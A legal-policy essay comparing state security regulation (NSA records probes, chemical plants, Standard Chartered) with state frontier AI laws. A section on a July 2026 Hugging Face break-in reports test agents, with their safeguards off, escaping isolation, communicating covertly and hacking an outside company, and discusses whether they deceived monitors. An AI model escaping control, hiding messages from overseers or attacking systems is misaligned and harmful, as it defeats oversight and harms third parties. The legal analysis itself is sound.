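New Jersey's attorney general sent subpoenas to ten carriers, demanding every document about their dealings with the NSA over call records. Missouri's utility commissioners asked how many Missouri customers' records AT&T had handed over. Maine's utility commission asked for the least, ordering Verizon to confirm under oath that its public denials of giving the NSA customer records were true. The Justice Department sued the Maine commission twelve days later. It also sued officials in New Jersey, Missouri, Connecticut and Vermont.

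General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told the court that even confirming or denying the companies' involvement would damage national security. If three carriers swore that they had never helped the NSA and a fourth refused to answer, a foreign spy would know to avoid the fourth.

A judicial panel sent the cases to Vaughn Walker, a federal judge in San Francisco, who rejected most of the government's arguments in *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* (2007). The government had argued, among other things, that the states were regulating the NSA itself, which the Constitution forbids. Walker replied that only the companies had to answer the questions, and that the state laws applied to every utility and every unauthorised disclosure, whoever received the records.

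The preemption arguments also failed. No federal statute expressly displaced the state laws. Congress hadn't occupied the field either, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the main federal law on spying inside the United States, anticipates that some surveillance disputes will reach state courts. The government also relied on a 1959 law that protects information about the NSA's activities. The judge saw no need to stop whole investigations, because the government could object to particular questions as they came up. He also said that executive orders on classified information don't displace state law unless they are necessary to carry out a federal statute.

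The government's last argument on federal power was that the states were intruding on foreign affairs. The judge thought the states' utility and privacy laws dealt with "mundane, local concerns" and had at most an incidental effect abroad.

The states still had no answers from the companies. The judge postponed a decision on the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence if disclosing it would harm national security. New Jersey had argued that the privilege may protect particular information but can't block an investigation, according to JURIST's *DOJ asks federal court to block state probes of NSA domestic spying* (2007). The government conceded that some of the states' questions fell outside the privilege, presumably including Connecticut's question about AT&T's published privacy policies. The judge planned to wait for a federal appeals court's ruling in a related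 case before deciding which investigations could proceed.

Congress acted first, passing the FISA Amendments Act in July 2008. Section 803 bars states from investigating a communications company's alleged help to an intelligence agency, requiring the company to disclose it, penalising the company for it or suing to force disclosure. The section also applied to investigations already under way. The Senate Intelligence Committee explained that states play an important part in regulating these companies but shouldn't regulate their relationship with the intelligence agencies.

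The states argued that section 803 violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to them the powers that the Constitution doesn't give the federal government. They relied on *Printz v. United States* (1997), in which the Supreme Court stopped Congress from making local police run background checks on gun buyers. The same judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* (2009). He blocked all five investigations, explaining that section 803 only forbids certain investigations and doesn't make state officials do anything.

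Vermont had narrowed its investigation after the 2007 ruling. AT&T and Verizon had told Congress that they gave customer information to law enforcement in many circumstances, and Vermont's utility board wanted to know whether their privacy policies were honest about this. The states told the court that the board had excluded any help to the NSA from its investigation. The judge blocked it anyway because it had begun as an attempt to find out about the NSA. He thought that separating the permitted questions from the forbidden ones would be pointless and costly. He added that a state could ask the same questions in a new investigation unrelated to intelligence work.

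Section 803 still appears in the March 2025 compilation of U.S. Congress' *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* (1978). The Act's definition of a communications company includes businesses that store or process data for the public over a network, so section 803 may also cover an AI company that runs a chatbot. If section 803 does apply, a state could still ask how the company protects its models, but not what the company does for the NSA.

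The collection of call records that state investigators had been asking about was real. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked a secret court order that required a Verizon subsidiary to hand over its customers' call records every day. Two years later a federal appeals court held that the law didn't authorise collection on that scale, and Congress ended the practice. State officials might have exposed the problem earlier, but without access to the classified files they would have struggled to check what the companies told them.

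### New Jersey's chemical plants

New Jersey has plants that hold large amounts of toxic chemicals close to cities. It passed its Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act after a 1984 disaster at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In November 2005 the state added security requirements. Plants had to report a security breach to the police and the state's counter-terrorism office within 15 minutes of discovering it, according to Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *New Jersey's Chemical Security Best Practices and Open Questions*.

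In 2006, Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security authority over the security of high-risk chemical plants. Plants had to tell the department which chemicals they held. The department then sorted the riskier plants into four tiers and reviewed their security plans. Congress barred it from rejecting a plan just because a particular measure was missing, so each plant could choose its own defences.

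A state that required specific measures could take away that freedom, which helps explain why the department wanted to be able to override state rules. In its April 2007 rule, the department said it might preempt future state rules on chemical security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security*. Michael Chertoff, the homeland security secretary, said the federal rule wouldn't displace what New Jersey had already done, KPBS reported in *States Feds Divide on Chemical Plant Rules* (2007). But a spokesman for Frank Lautenberg, the state's senior senator, complained that the rule would stop New Jersey from going any further, according to Government Executive's *Final chemical security rules impose limits on state laws* (2007).

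Lautenberg won when President Bush signed a spending law in December 2007 that lets states adopt chemical-security rules "more stringent" than the federal ones "unless there is an actual conflict" between the two. The department's own rule had also displaced state laws that hindered or frustrated its purposes, a much vaguer test, and the department could have rewritten its rule but not a statute. Chemical Facility Security News (2007), a specialist blog, therefore understated the change when it said this savings clause only repeated the department's rule, which it described as displacing only conflicting state laws. The new wording still wasn't perfectly clear, and a later post, Chemical Facility Security News (2008), predicted that both sides could litigate over what counted as an actual conflict.

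New Jersey went further in May 2008, when it required more plants to review whether they could switch to safer chemicals or processes, although it didn't make them switch. A spokesman for the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's trade group, said plants had no trouble complying with the state's reviews but wasted time documenting decisions they were already considering. In Claims Journal's *N.J. Mandates Safety Reviews for Facilities with Hazardous Chemicals* (2008), he added that the paperwork drew attention away from physical security, cybersecurity and background checks. He may have been right, but he offered no figures. Companies make a similar complaint about having to file duplicate reports of cyberattacks.

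New Jersey's stricter rules didn't guarantee good security. *Chemical Security in New Jersey* (2013), written when the federal programme was new, found gaps in how plants protected their chemicals and how agencies shared information. It also raised doubts about whether officials could coordinate a regional response to a large attack.

Congress kept the savings clause when it rewrote the programme in 2014, but in July 2023 it let the programme expire. CISA, which ran it by then, could no longer inspect plants, make them follow their security plans or check their workers against the government's terrorist watchlist. Congress still hadn't revived the programme two years later. Federal environmental and workplace-safety rules still applied to many of the plants.

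New Jersey's programme also continued, because it rests on state law. If Congress had barred states from setting stricter rules in 2007, New Jersey might have had to rebuild its programme after the federal one ended. But the state programme only partly replaced the federal one, because a review of safer chemicals doesn't identify workers with terrorist links. Most states had no comparable programme.

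### Standard Chartered and Iran

DFS was less than a year old when, on 6 August 2012, it issued an order against Standard Chartered, a British bank with a licensed branch in New York. In the order, DFS accused the bank of hiding Iranian clients' involvement in about 60,000 payments worth at least $250 billion. It alleged that staff had removed information identifying those clients from payment messages sent through New York. The bank had nine days to prepare for a hearing on why it should keep its licence.

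The federal government decides which payments its sanctions on Iran forbid, and several federal agencies were already investigating Standard Chartered when New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) brought its case. Until November 2008, the Treasury had allowed some payments for Iranian customers to pass through New York if they began and ended at non-Iranian foreign banks. Standard Chartered said that nearly all its payments qualified and that those that broke the rules totaled less than $14 million. News reports described federal officials as angry that DFS had gone ahead alone. DFS had set the timing, and its figure of $250 billion in payments suggested far more wrongdoing than the bank admitted.

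DFS built most of its case on New York banking law, which requires a licensed bank to keep accurate records and deal honestly with its examiners. An examiner can't tell a permitted payment from a forbidden one if someone has deleted the customer's name. DFS also accused the bank of evading federal sanctions, which was the accusation most open to the objection that the state was interfering with foreign policy.

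No court considered such a claim, because the bank settled the day before the hearing. It agreed to pay DFS $340 million and accept an outside monitor. In December it settled with federal agencies and the Manhattan district attorney for another $327 million. DFS's action didn't prevent a federal settlement, though nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether it made one easier or harder to reach. The agencies later worked together more closely, and in 2019 DFS joined federal and British authorities in announcing settlements worth $1.1 billion with the same bank, mostly over further sanctions violations.

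DFS won because it controlled the licence. Without its New York branch, Standard Chartered would have lost direct access to the dollar payment system, so it couldn't risk a long court fight even if it had a good defence. The case is good evidence of how much power a state licensing agency has over a global bank, but it provides little evidence about what the Constitution allows.

### State laws that intrude on foreign policy

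The Supreme Court has struck down state laws that interfered with the president's foreign policy. In 1996 Massachusetts restricted state purchases from companies doing business with Burma, because of its military government's human-rights record. Three months later Congress imposed its own sanctions on Burma and let the president tighten or lift them. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), all nine justices agreed that federal law preempted the state's. The president couldn't offer Burma relief from sanctions in a negotiation if Massachusetts kept punishing the same companies. Massachusetts argued that it shared the federal government's goal, but the Court said that a shared goal did not remove the conflict between their methods.

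*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) went further. California had ordered insurers to disclose policies that they or their affiliates sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their families could trace unpaid claims. An insurer that refused could lose its state licence. President Clinton had meanwhile reached agreements with European governments that steered these claims to a voluntary international commission. The majority said California was using "an iron fist where the President has consistently chosen kid gloves", and the Court struck down the state law by five votes to four, even though neither the agreements nor any act of Congress expressly displaced it.

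A bank in Standard Chartered's position would have cited *Garamendi*, since both disputes involved a state regulator threatening to revoke a licence over matters that reached abroad. DFS could have answered that it needed honest records for its own examinations and was leaving Iran policy to the Treasury. The Court also limited *Garamendi* in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), describing this line of cases as concerning agreements to settle claims against foreign governments or nationals, so a president can't use the precedent to override just any state law he dislikes.

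### Entrepreneurial federalism

In *Federalism and the New National Security*, Deeks and Eichensehr contrast entrepreneurial federalism with cooperative federalism, in which states help run a federal programme, such as Medicaid, within limits that Congress sets. Entrepreneurial states use their own powers to take on a security role that the federal government did not assign them. The term applies whether or not they do any good. When federal agencies restricted Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus product, on their own systems in 2017, California quickly did the same. A dozen states have since restricted DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, on some government devices.

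Deeks and Eichensehr think judges will be tempted to strike down too many of these laws. Judges usually defer to the president on security, and the federal government now has so many sanctions and investment controls that a challenger can often find one that appears to conflict with a state law. Deeks and Eichensehr favour narrow rulings, which would leave states room to fill gaps in federal protection.

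In 2022 New Jersey barred its agencies from contracting with companies linked to Russia or Belarus. It blacklisted Kyocera, an office-equipment supplier, only because Kyocera's Japanese parent also owned a Russian company. Kyocera was complying with federal sanctions, which were much narrower. A federal judge found that the state law conflicted with those sanctions but blocked it only as it applied to Kyocera, because the law might be valid against a company that was itself under federal sanctions. New Jersey then cut its list to match the federal one.

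By contrast, the judge who blocked Montana's TikTok ban relied partly on the federal government's exclusive power over foreign affairs. For preemption, he could have relied only on the ban's likely conflict with the ongoing federal review of TikTok's security risks. He also thought the ban probably violated the right to free speech, so a narrower ruling on preemption would have led to the same result.

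The article also urges Congress to specify in its security statutes what states may do. Congress did this in section 803, which closed its subject to the states, and in the chemical-plant clause, which left its subject largely open to them. Both provisions were much easier to apply than the prohibition in *Garamendi*, which the justices had to infer from the president's diplomacy.

Motomura gives the best reply in *The New National Security and the Old Federalism* (2026). He doubts that judges can tell when a state is helping, because a gap in federal law may be deliberate. If a state put surveillance cameras on every street corner to help enforce federal drug laws, it would probably catch more dealers, but Congress might have accepted weaker enforcement to protect people's privacy. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a crime for unauthorised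 immigrants to work, because Congress had chosen to punish employers rather than workers.

Motomura adds that a state law can change federal policy even after a court strikes it down. In 1994 California voters approved Proposition 187, which restricted undocumented residents' access to public benefits. A federal judge found that federal law preempted it, but its supporters turned to Congress, which passed tougher immigration laws two years later. Judges therefore don't have to uphold a state law for it to influence the national debate.

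Motomura's point about deliberate gaps is persuasive where Congress has written detailed rules and clearly weighed the alternatives. It is weaker where Congress has passed no law, because members may have wanted a rule and failed to agree on one. Judges who treat every gap as a decision would let a deadlocked Congress displace state law without passing anything. Motomura doesn't want to exclude states from security, and he agrees that broad preemption is dangerous because officials can call almost anything "national security."

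### Which state rules survive

States have usually been able to hold companies to ordinary duties, such as securing a plant or keeping honest bank records, but they have failed when they tried to investigate secret federal operations. There are few cases, though, and some don't fit this pattern.

The telephone investigations survived the first broad challenge to the states' authority and failed only after Congress passed section 803. A court had therefore not treated the NSA's involvement as enough to disqualify the states. Even without section 803, the state secrets privilege might have kept the most important answers from the states.

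*Garamendi* is the clearest case of a state losing even though its law looked like ordinary financial regulation and involved no secret operation. The Court struck down a duty on insurers to disclose old policies. Massachusetts and New Jersey also lost cases over laws governing their own purchasing, which states normally control. Each of these laws put pressure on companies over events abroad that the president was already handling by other means.

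Even a state law aimed at foreigners can survive an early court challenge. In 2023 Florida barred most people domiciled in China from buying land there unless they were American citizens or permanent residents. An appeals court temporarily protected two of the challengers because it thought federal law on foreign investment probably preempted the state law. But in November 2025 a panel of the same court refused, 2–1, to block the law while the case continued. The trial judge had seen the law as a rule about land and security, not an attempt to put pressure on a foreign government.

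The purpose of a state rule therefore seems to matter more than how ordinary it looks. Vermont couldn't even ask about privacy policies after a judge decided its investigation was really about the NSA. A state is safest if its rule applies to every company in an industry, whatever countries they deal with, and officials can enforce it without learning what the federal security agencies are doing. Part 500 and the breach-notification laws meet both conditions, which may be why the security agencies have left them alone.

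## What have state frontier AI laws taken from cybersecurity regulation?

Part 500 and the state frontier AI laws both require companies to write down how they manage risk, review the plan every year and report serious incidents to the state. Part 500 also requires particular controls, such as multi-factor authentication, whereas the AI laws mostly let developers choose their own safeguards and penalise large developers that don't follow their published plans.

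New York and Illinois took most of their wording from California's SB 53, so anything they borrowed from cybersecurity law came partly through that bill. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version, closer to California's law, in March 2026. The amended Act still differs from SB 53 in its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Illinois also chose and which matches the deadline in Part 500 and CIRCIA.

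### The four rules compared

The table draws on the text of California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315 as enacted).

| | Part 500 | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | Since 2017 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
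| **Who is covered** | Firms that operate under New York's banking, insurance or financial services laws | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Frontier developers with models developed, deployed or operating in New York; most duties on large ones | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones |
| **Registration** | No separate one; firms already need a licence or similar | None | Large developers, every two years | Large developers, every year |
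| **Written programme** | Security programme with required controls, based on a risk assessment | Large developers publish a plan for catastrophic risks | Large developers publish a plan for catastrophic risks | Large developers publish a plan for catastrophic risks, from 2028 |
| **Incident report** | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Imminent risk of death or serious injury** | No special deadline | 24 hours, to police or another suitable authority | 24 hours, to police or another suitable authority | 24 hours, to police or another suitable authority |
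| **Audit** | Independent audit for the largest firms; their own staff can do it | None | None | Yearly outside audit of large developers, from 2028 |
| **Regulator** | DFS | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general sues | DIGIT, within DFS; attorney general sues | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general sues |
| **Penalty** | DFS can fine a firm or revoke its licence | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for not registering | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for not registering |

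All three AI laws require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but their fines for failing to report apply only to large developers. A start-up earning $100 million a year could raise enough money from investors to train a very powerful model. New York's RAISE Act would require it to report an incident within 72 hours but sets no fine if it doesn't, so the attorney general would have to use another law against it.

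The 72-hour deadlines also start at different points. Under Part 500, the 72 hours start only when the firm determines that an incident has occurred, so a slow investigation can delay the report. An AI developer in New York should find it harder to delay its report this way, because its 72 hours can begin once it knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. Illinois uses the same test.

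The 24-hour warning goes to whoever can deal with the danger, such as the police. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that, according to DIGIT, companies giving this warning must still send the state their 72-hour report.

A developer can meet all three states' deadlines by reporting every critical safety incident within 72 hours. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) argues that the three laws have created a de facto national standard for safety and incident reporting. That is fair for incident reports, because the states define a critical safety incident the same way. It is less true of registration, which California doesn't require, and of audits, which only Illinois requires.

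### Developers set their own standards

Each law requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework", which explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is broadly a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

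Among other subjects, the framework must cover how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects the weights of unreleased models, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model before release. If the developer releases a model without that test, the attorney general can sue it for breaking its own framework. But if the framework promises only that the developer's own staff will run the tests, the attorney general can't require outside biologists. The developer can also weaken a promise, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

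This gives a careful company some reason to promise less. Part 500 largely avoids the problem by specifying the main controls itself. Regulators could do that because banks had used encryption for years and examiners knew how to check it. A fixed list of safeguards would be much harder to write for models whose abilities change with every release.

The AI laws also lack Part 500's annual certification, which Big I New York's *Certification of Material Compliance* notes that even small insurance agencies have to file. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer files a disclosure statement giving its addresses, main owners and contacts, but no executive has to certify that the company followed its framework. DIGIT can require more information in the statement, so it could probably add a question about compliance.

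Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. New York's bill originally required outside auditors too, but legislators removed the requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The Illinois auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. This is stricter than Part 500's audit rule. But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, so a developer that carefully follows a weak framework could pass.

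### How the laws protect national security

All three laws let developers redact their published documents where necessary to protect national security, public safety, cybersecurity or trade secrets, or to comply with other laws. For example, a developer might publish the finding that its model gave little help with a nuclear weapon but black out the testers' questions. Developers must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

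The company makes this decision without asking a federal or state agency. Breach-notification laws are stricter, because a company can delay a notice to protect an investigation only if the police ask it to. Letting the developer decide spares state officials from handling dangerous or secret material, but it lets a company hide embarrassing results by calling them a security risk. If the attorney general suspected this, the full version would be the most useful evidence.

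Illinois auditors are entitled to see the unredacted documents. To protect secrets, the developer can make them read the material at its offices and forbid them to take notes. The developer still couldn't show classified test results to an auditor who lacks a security clearance, because federal law controls who may see them. An outside auditor could therefore miss some of the most serious risks.

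The second protection is confidentiality. Members of the public can't use state open-records laws to obtain incident reports or the summaries of internal risks that large developers normally send every three months. Illinois also exempts the auditors' notes. New York's exemption seems to contain a drafting mistake. It refers to risk assessments submitted under section 1421 of the Act, but developers submit them under section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, but the legislature should correct it.

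CIRCIA protects companies more than the state AI laws do, because it also limits how state regulators can use their incident reports. The state AI laws keep reports from the public but don't stop the attorney general from using them against the company. A developer therefore has reason to have its lawyers write the report, which may make it less useful to engineers trying to prevent another incident.

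The states can also share what they receive. California's attorney general or Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to national security and the developer's cybersecurity. Illinois has almost the same rule. New York lets DIGIT share more widely, with any "other governmental entities", and DIGIT may consider national security but doesn't have to. Of the three states, only New York expressly allows officials to share the quarterly risk summaries as well.

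None of these laws requires the state to tell a federal agency anything. If a developer reported to California that its model had helped someone design a pathogen, officials there could send the report to the FBI or keep it to themselves. They would almost certainly send it, but a duty to do so would be better, because federal agencies are more likely to know whether the same person has tried elsewhere.

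The laws are also written to avoid regulating the federal government's own use of AI. All three exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk, so damage from a lawful military cyberattack that used a model wouldn't count. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. The New York and Illinois laws have no such clause, so a developer facing that conflict there would have to argue that federal law preempts the state's rule.

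### When a federal rule can replace a state one

Part 500 has no federal equivalence clause, but all three AI laws do. The clauses replace different things.

California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can follow instead of the state's incident-reporting section, including the 24-hour warning. The federal rule must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its incident-reporting standards must be at least roughly as strict as the state's. It doesn't have to require reports to California. A developer that follows the federal rule must still publish its framework and safety reports, send the state its quarterly risk summaries and protect whistleblowers.

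In New York, DIGIT can also choose to accept a federal rule, and again only for incident reports. The main difference from California is that developers must send DIGIT a copy of each federal report when they file it. California could therefore lose information by accepting a federal rule, while New York would not.

Illinois goes much further by letting a qualifying federal rule replace the whole Act, to the extent that the developer meets the federal standards. But the rule must also require independent audits about as strict as the state's. The Illinois agency must designate any federal rule that meets the conditions, whereas California and New York can refuse.

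Suppose Congress required developers to report the same incidents to the Commerce Department within 48 hours but didn't require audits. California could accept those reports in place of the ones required by its own law. New York could too, as long as it got copies. Illinois couldn't, so the developer would still have to file there. If Congress later added audits as strict as those in Illinois, the state would have to accept the federal rule, perhaps even in place of duties that Congress hadn't considered, such as registration. The phrase "to the extent" may prevent that, but it is ambiguous.

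In each case, state officials decide whether the federal rule is good enough, and the developer decides whether to use it. A developer that chooses the federal rule and then breaks it also breaks state law, which could make voluntary federal guidance enforceable. If California designated a federal guidance document and a large developer opted to follow it but then didn't, the state attorney general could sue the developer, even though no federal agency could.

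CIRCIA probably wouldn't qualify, because Congress wrote it to collect reports of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, not to reduce catastrophic risks from AI models. Congress hasn't passed a comprehensive AI law that would qualify, so for now the clauses mainly show what each state would be willing to give up.

New York's version is the best of the three because it removes the need to write two different reports but still lets state officials see what happened.

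### New York's AI office

Hochul announced DIGIT, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, in January 2026. It reports to the DFS superintendent. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that DFS employees with expertise in cybersecurity, AI and technology regulation were already working on the Act in September. The state's technology office and homeland security division were helping.

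DIGIT's first full-time hire was Marc Gilman, whom Hochul named deputy director for the RAISE Act on 21 September. He had been general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, which sells AI security and compliance products, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. The article also reports that the state has budgeted $10.4 million to implement the Act, including computer systems and staff, but hasn't announced how large the office will be.

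As a compliance lawyer, Gilman is a sensible first hire for an office that has to register companies and check their filings, but is less suited to judging whether a developer's biological tests are any good. The state may get that expertise from a new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes plans for the centre to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and work with DIGIT to review developers' frameworks. But the Act doesn't require developers to give the centre access to their models.

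DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect. After that, a large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York only if it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the office's costs. California doesn't charge developers for its programme.

The penalty for not registering is small. After a hearing, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 a day, which comes to $365,000 a year for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The company would also owe its unpaid share of the costs, and the attorney general might be able to seek a larger penalty for failing to file a required document. A state spokesperson declined to explain to reporters how enforcement would work.

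For most other violations, DIGIT has to rely on the attorney general, Letitia James, who must win in court before a company faces the large penalties. The RAISE Act gives DIGIT no express power to send examiners into an AI company. Being inside DFS gives DIGIT colleagues who know how to run a reporting system, but only a small part of the power that DFS has over banks.

On 17 November James announced a new AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, which will lead enforcement of the Act. The Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) says it appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted entirely to AI. The office was still recruiting lawyers for it in late November, about five weeks before the Act was due to take effect. The unit will also enforce chatbot laws and advise on other investigations, so it won't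 spend all its time on frontier developers.

DIGIT does have one significant power of its own, which is to write rules implementing the Act. It may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. For example, it could ask developers what they changed after an incident. Hochul may want the legislature to go further. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that her government is considering a requirement for emergency switches that could isolate or shut down a model that escapes control.

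### Sharing reports between states

Under these laws, New York's DIGIT will receive confidential reports about models that only their developers can use, but most states have no right to see those reports. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, published by the national-security site Lawfare, suggests that New York share the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

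His argument begins with unreleased models, because developers often run more advanced models internally than the ones they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. A state that relies on published safety reports might learn about a dangerous model only when it goes on sale. New York's quarterly summaries should give earlier warning, and using an existing platform would save the time and cost of building a new one.

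The RAISE Act supports the idea of states sharing incident reports, since "other governmental entities" is broad enough to include other states. Sharing could help even California, which gives developers 15 days to report an incident. New York's DIGIT could pass on the report it receives within 72 hours while California was still waiting for its own.

California and Illinois would find it harder to share reports with New York. They allow their officials to send reports to the federal government and to state agencies, which most naturally means agencies of their own state. New York might therefore share its reports and get little back. Sending New York's reports to them would also be difficult, because the California and Illinois offices that handle AI incidents are emergency-management agencies, not financial regulators, and would need access to the platform or a colleague willing to pass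 reports on.

The reports might also lose some protection when New York shares them with other states. New York's open-records exemption binds New York officials, but another state's law governs what that state must release. California's exemption covers reports that developers submit to the Office of Emergency Services, so it may not cover a copy that New York sends. A state with no frontier AI law would have to rely on its general exemptions for security information or trade secrets.

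New York could reduce these risks by removing technical details from the reports and sharing them only with states that agree to keep them secret. It should do both, because foreign spies would also be interested in how a model escaped its controls. Most states would need to know only what happened, whether their residents are in danger and whom to call. New York could share that information without waiting for its legislature to act.

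### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data sets, shows how the reporting rules might work. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, which are AI models that can take actions on a computer. Narayan explains that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block high-risk hacking. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Most of them were copies of a research model that OpenAI hadn't released.

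Only SB 53 was in force at the time. It can apply to unreleased models, and OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million. Assuming the research model took more than 10^26 operations to train, OpenAI had to report the break-in to California within 15 days if it was a "critical safety incident". An event can qualify in four ways under the law.

The first is unauthorised access to, or alteration or theft of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury. The break-in isn't known to have hurt anyone, so it wouldn't count even if the agents had copied another company's weights. This is a surprising gap in a security law. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of OpenAI's most advanced model and nobody was hurt, OpenAI might not have to report the theft.

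An event also qualifies if it causes harm because a catastrophic risk has "materialized". The break-in meets part of the definition of catastrophic risk, since the agents carried out a cyberattack and escaped their developer's control. But the definition also requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The more natural reading is that the catastrophe has to happen, which would exclude the break-in, though a lawyer could argue that any harm counts if the event might have become a catastrophe.

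Losing control of a model is the third way, but again only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, at least for a time, without any known injury.

Only the fourth plausibly fits. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Breaking into a real company's systems is good evidence of higher risk, although OpenAI could argue that the agents would have been less dangerous with their normal safeguards on.

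It is harder to tell whether the agents deceived OpenAI. Disguising messages so that OpenAI's monitors wouldn't notice them would be deception, but finding an unsecured way in or using a communication channel that engineers forgot to close would not. The answer depends on the agents' records, which OpenAI is in the best position to examine.

There is also an exception for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI could point out that the agents were in a test, but it was testing whether they could hack, not whether they would deceive their developer and escape. The exception makes sense for a test that gives a model a fake chance to escape, because nothing real happens if the model takes it. It shouldn't cover an attack on an outside company.

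SB 53 probably required OpenAI to file a report if the agents had hidden what they were doing from the company, but probably not if they had only exploited a mistake in how they were isolated. The result would be the same under the New York and Illinois laws because they use the same definition. If a report was required, their 72-hour deadline would have made it due sooner.

That is a serious weakness in all three laws. A bank under Part 500 must report a serious attack even if nobody is hurt. A state that wants early warning of dangerous AI should at least hear about any model that breaks into another company's systems without permission. DIGIT might be able to require such reports under its power to add reporting duties, though a developer could argue that this would rewrite the legislature's definition.

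OpenAI had other duties under SB 53 that didn't depend on the definition. It had to send California summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, and an assessment made after July could well have covered the break-in. It also had to follow its own framework, including its commitments on models getting around oversight. An employee responsible for these risks could have reported a violation to the state attorney general, and OpenAI couldn't lawfully punish them for it.

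The public has no right to see any of these documents. If OpenAI reported the break-in, a journalist couldn't get the report through a records request to the Office of Emergency Services. The office may pass a report to federal agencies, but the law doesn't require it to announce this. Its first annual summary of incidents is due from 1 January 2027. The summary must be anonymized and leave out anything that would endanger security, so it may reveal little more than how many incidents the office reviewed.

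States can also respond under laws that aren't specific to AI. The Legal 500 reports that a few unnamed states have filed or are considering actions over AI agents that broke into other organisations' websites. The attorneys general have generally relied on consumer-protection laws. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* reports that James also intends to use the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows civil suits over hacking, and can enforce New York's law on protecting personal data. These laws let a state act after a break-in even if no one died. But the state has to learn of the break-in first, and the frontier AI laws may not have required anyone to report this one.

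## Where does the comparison with frontier AI fail?

State frontier AI laws borrow from cybersecurity regulation, but differences between the two fields could make state rules less suitable for AI. In 2024, while California's legislature considered SB 1047, OpenAI and several members of Congress argued that frontier AI raises questions of national interest that only the federal government should settle.

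### The national-security argument

In its August 2024 letter, OpenAI warned that states would "dilute the already limited expertise" in government and argued that federal rules would help the United States keep its advantage over countries such as China. It added that decisions about openly released models affect export controls and investment rules, which are federal matters. OpenAI left issues such as hiring bias and deepfakes to the states, along with building data centres and power plants.

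OpenAI compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which it said the federal government mainly regulates. The comparison doesn't help its case much, because states also regulate both. State utility commissions regulate telephone companies, which is why Maine and Missouri could question Verizon and AT&T about the NSA, and every state's breach-notification law applies to internet companies.

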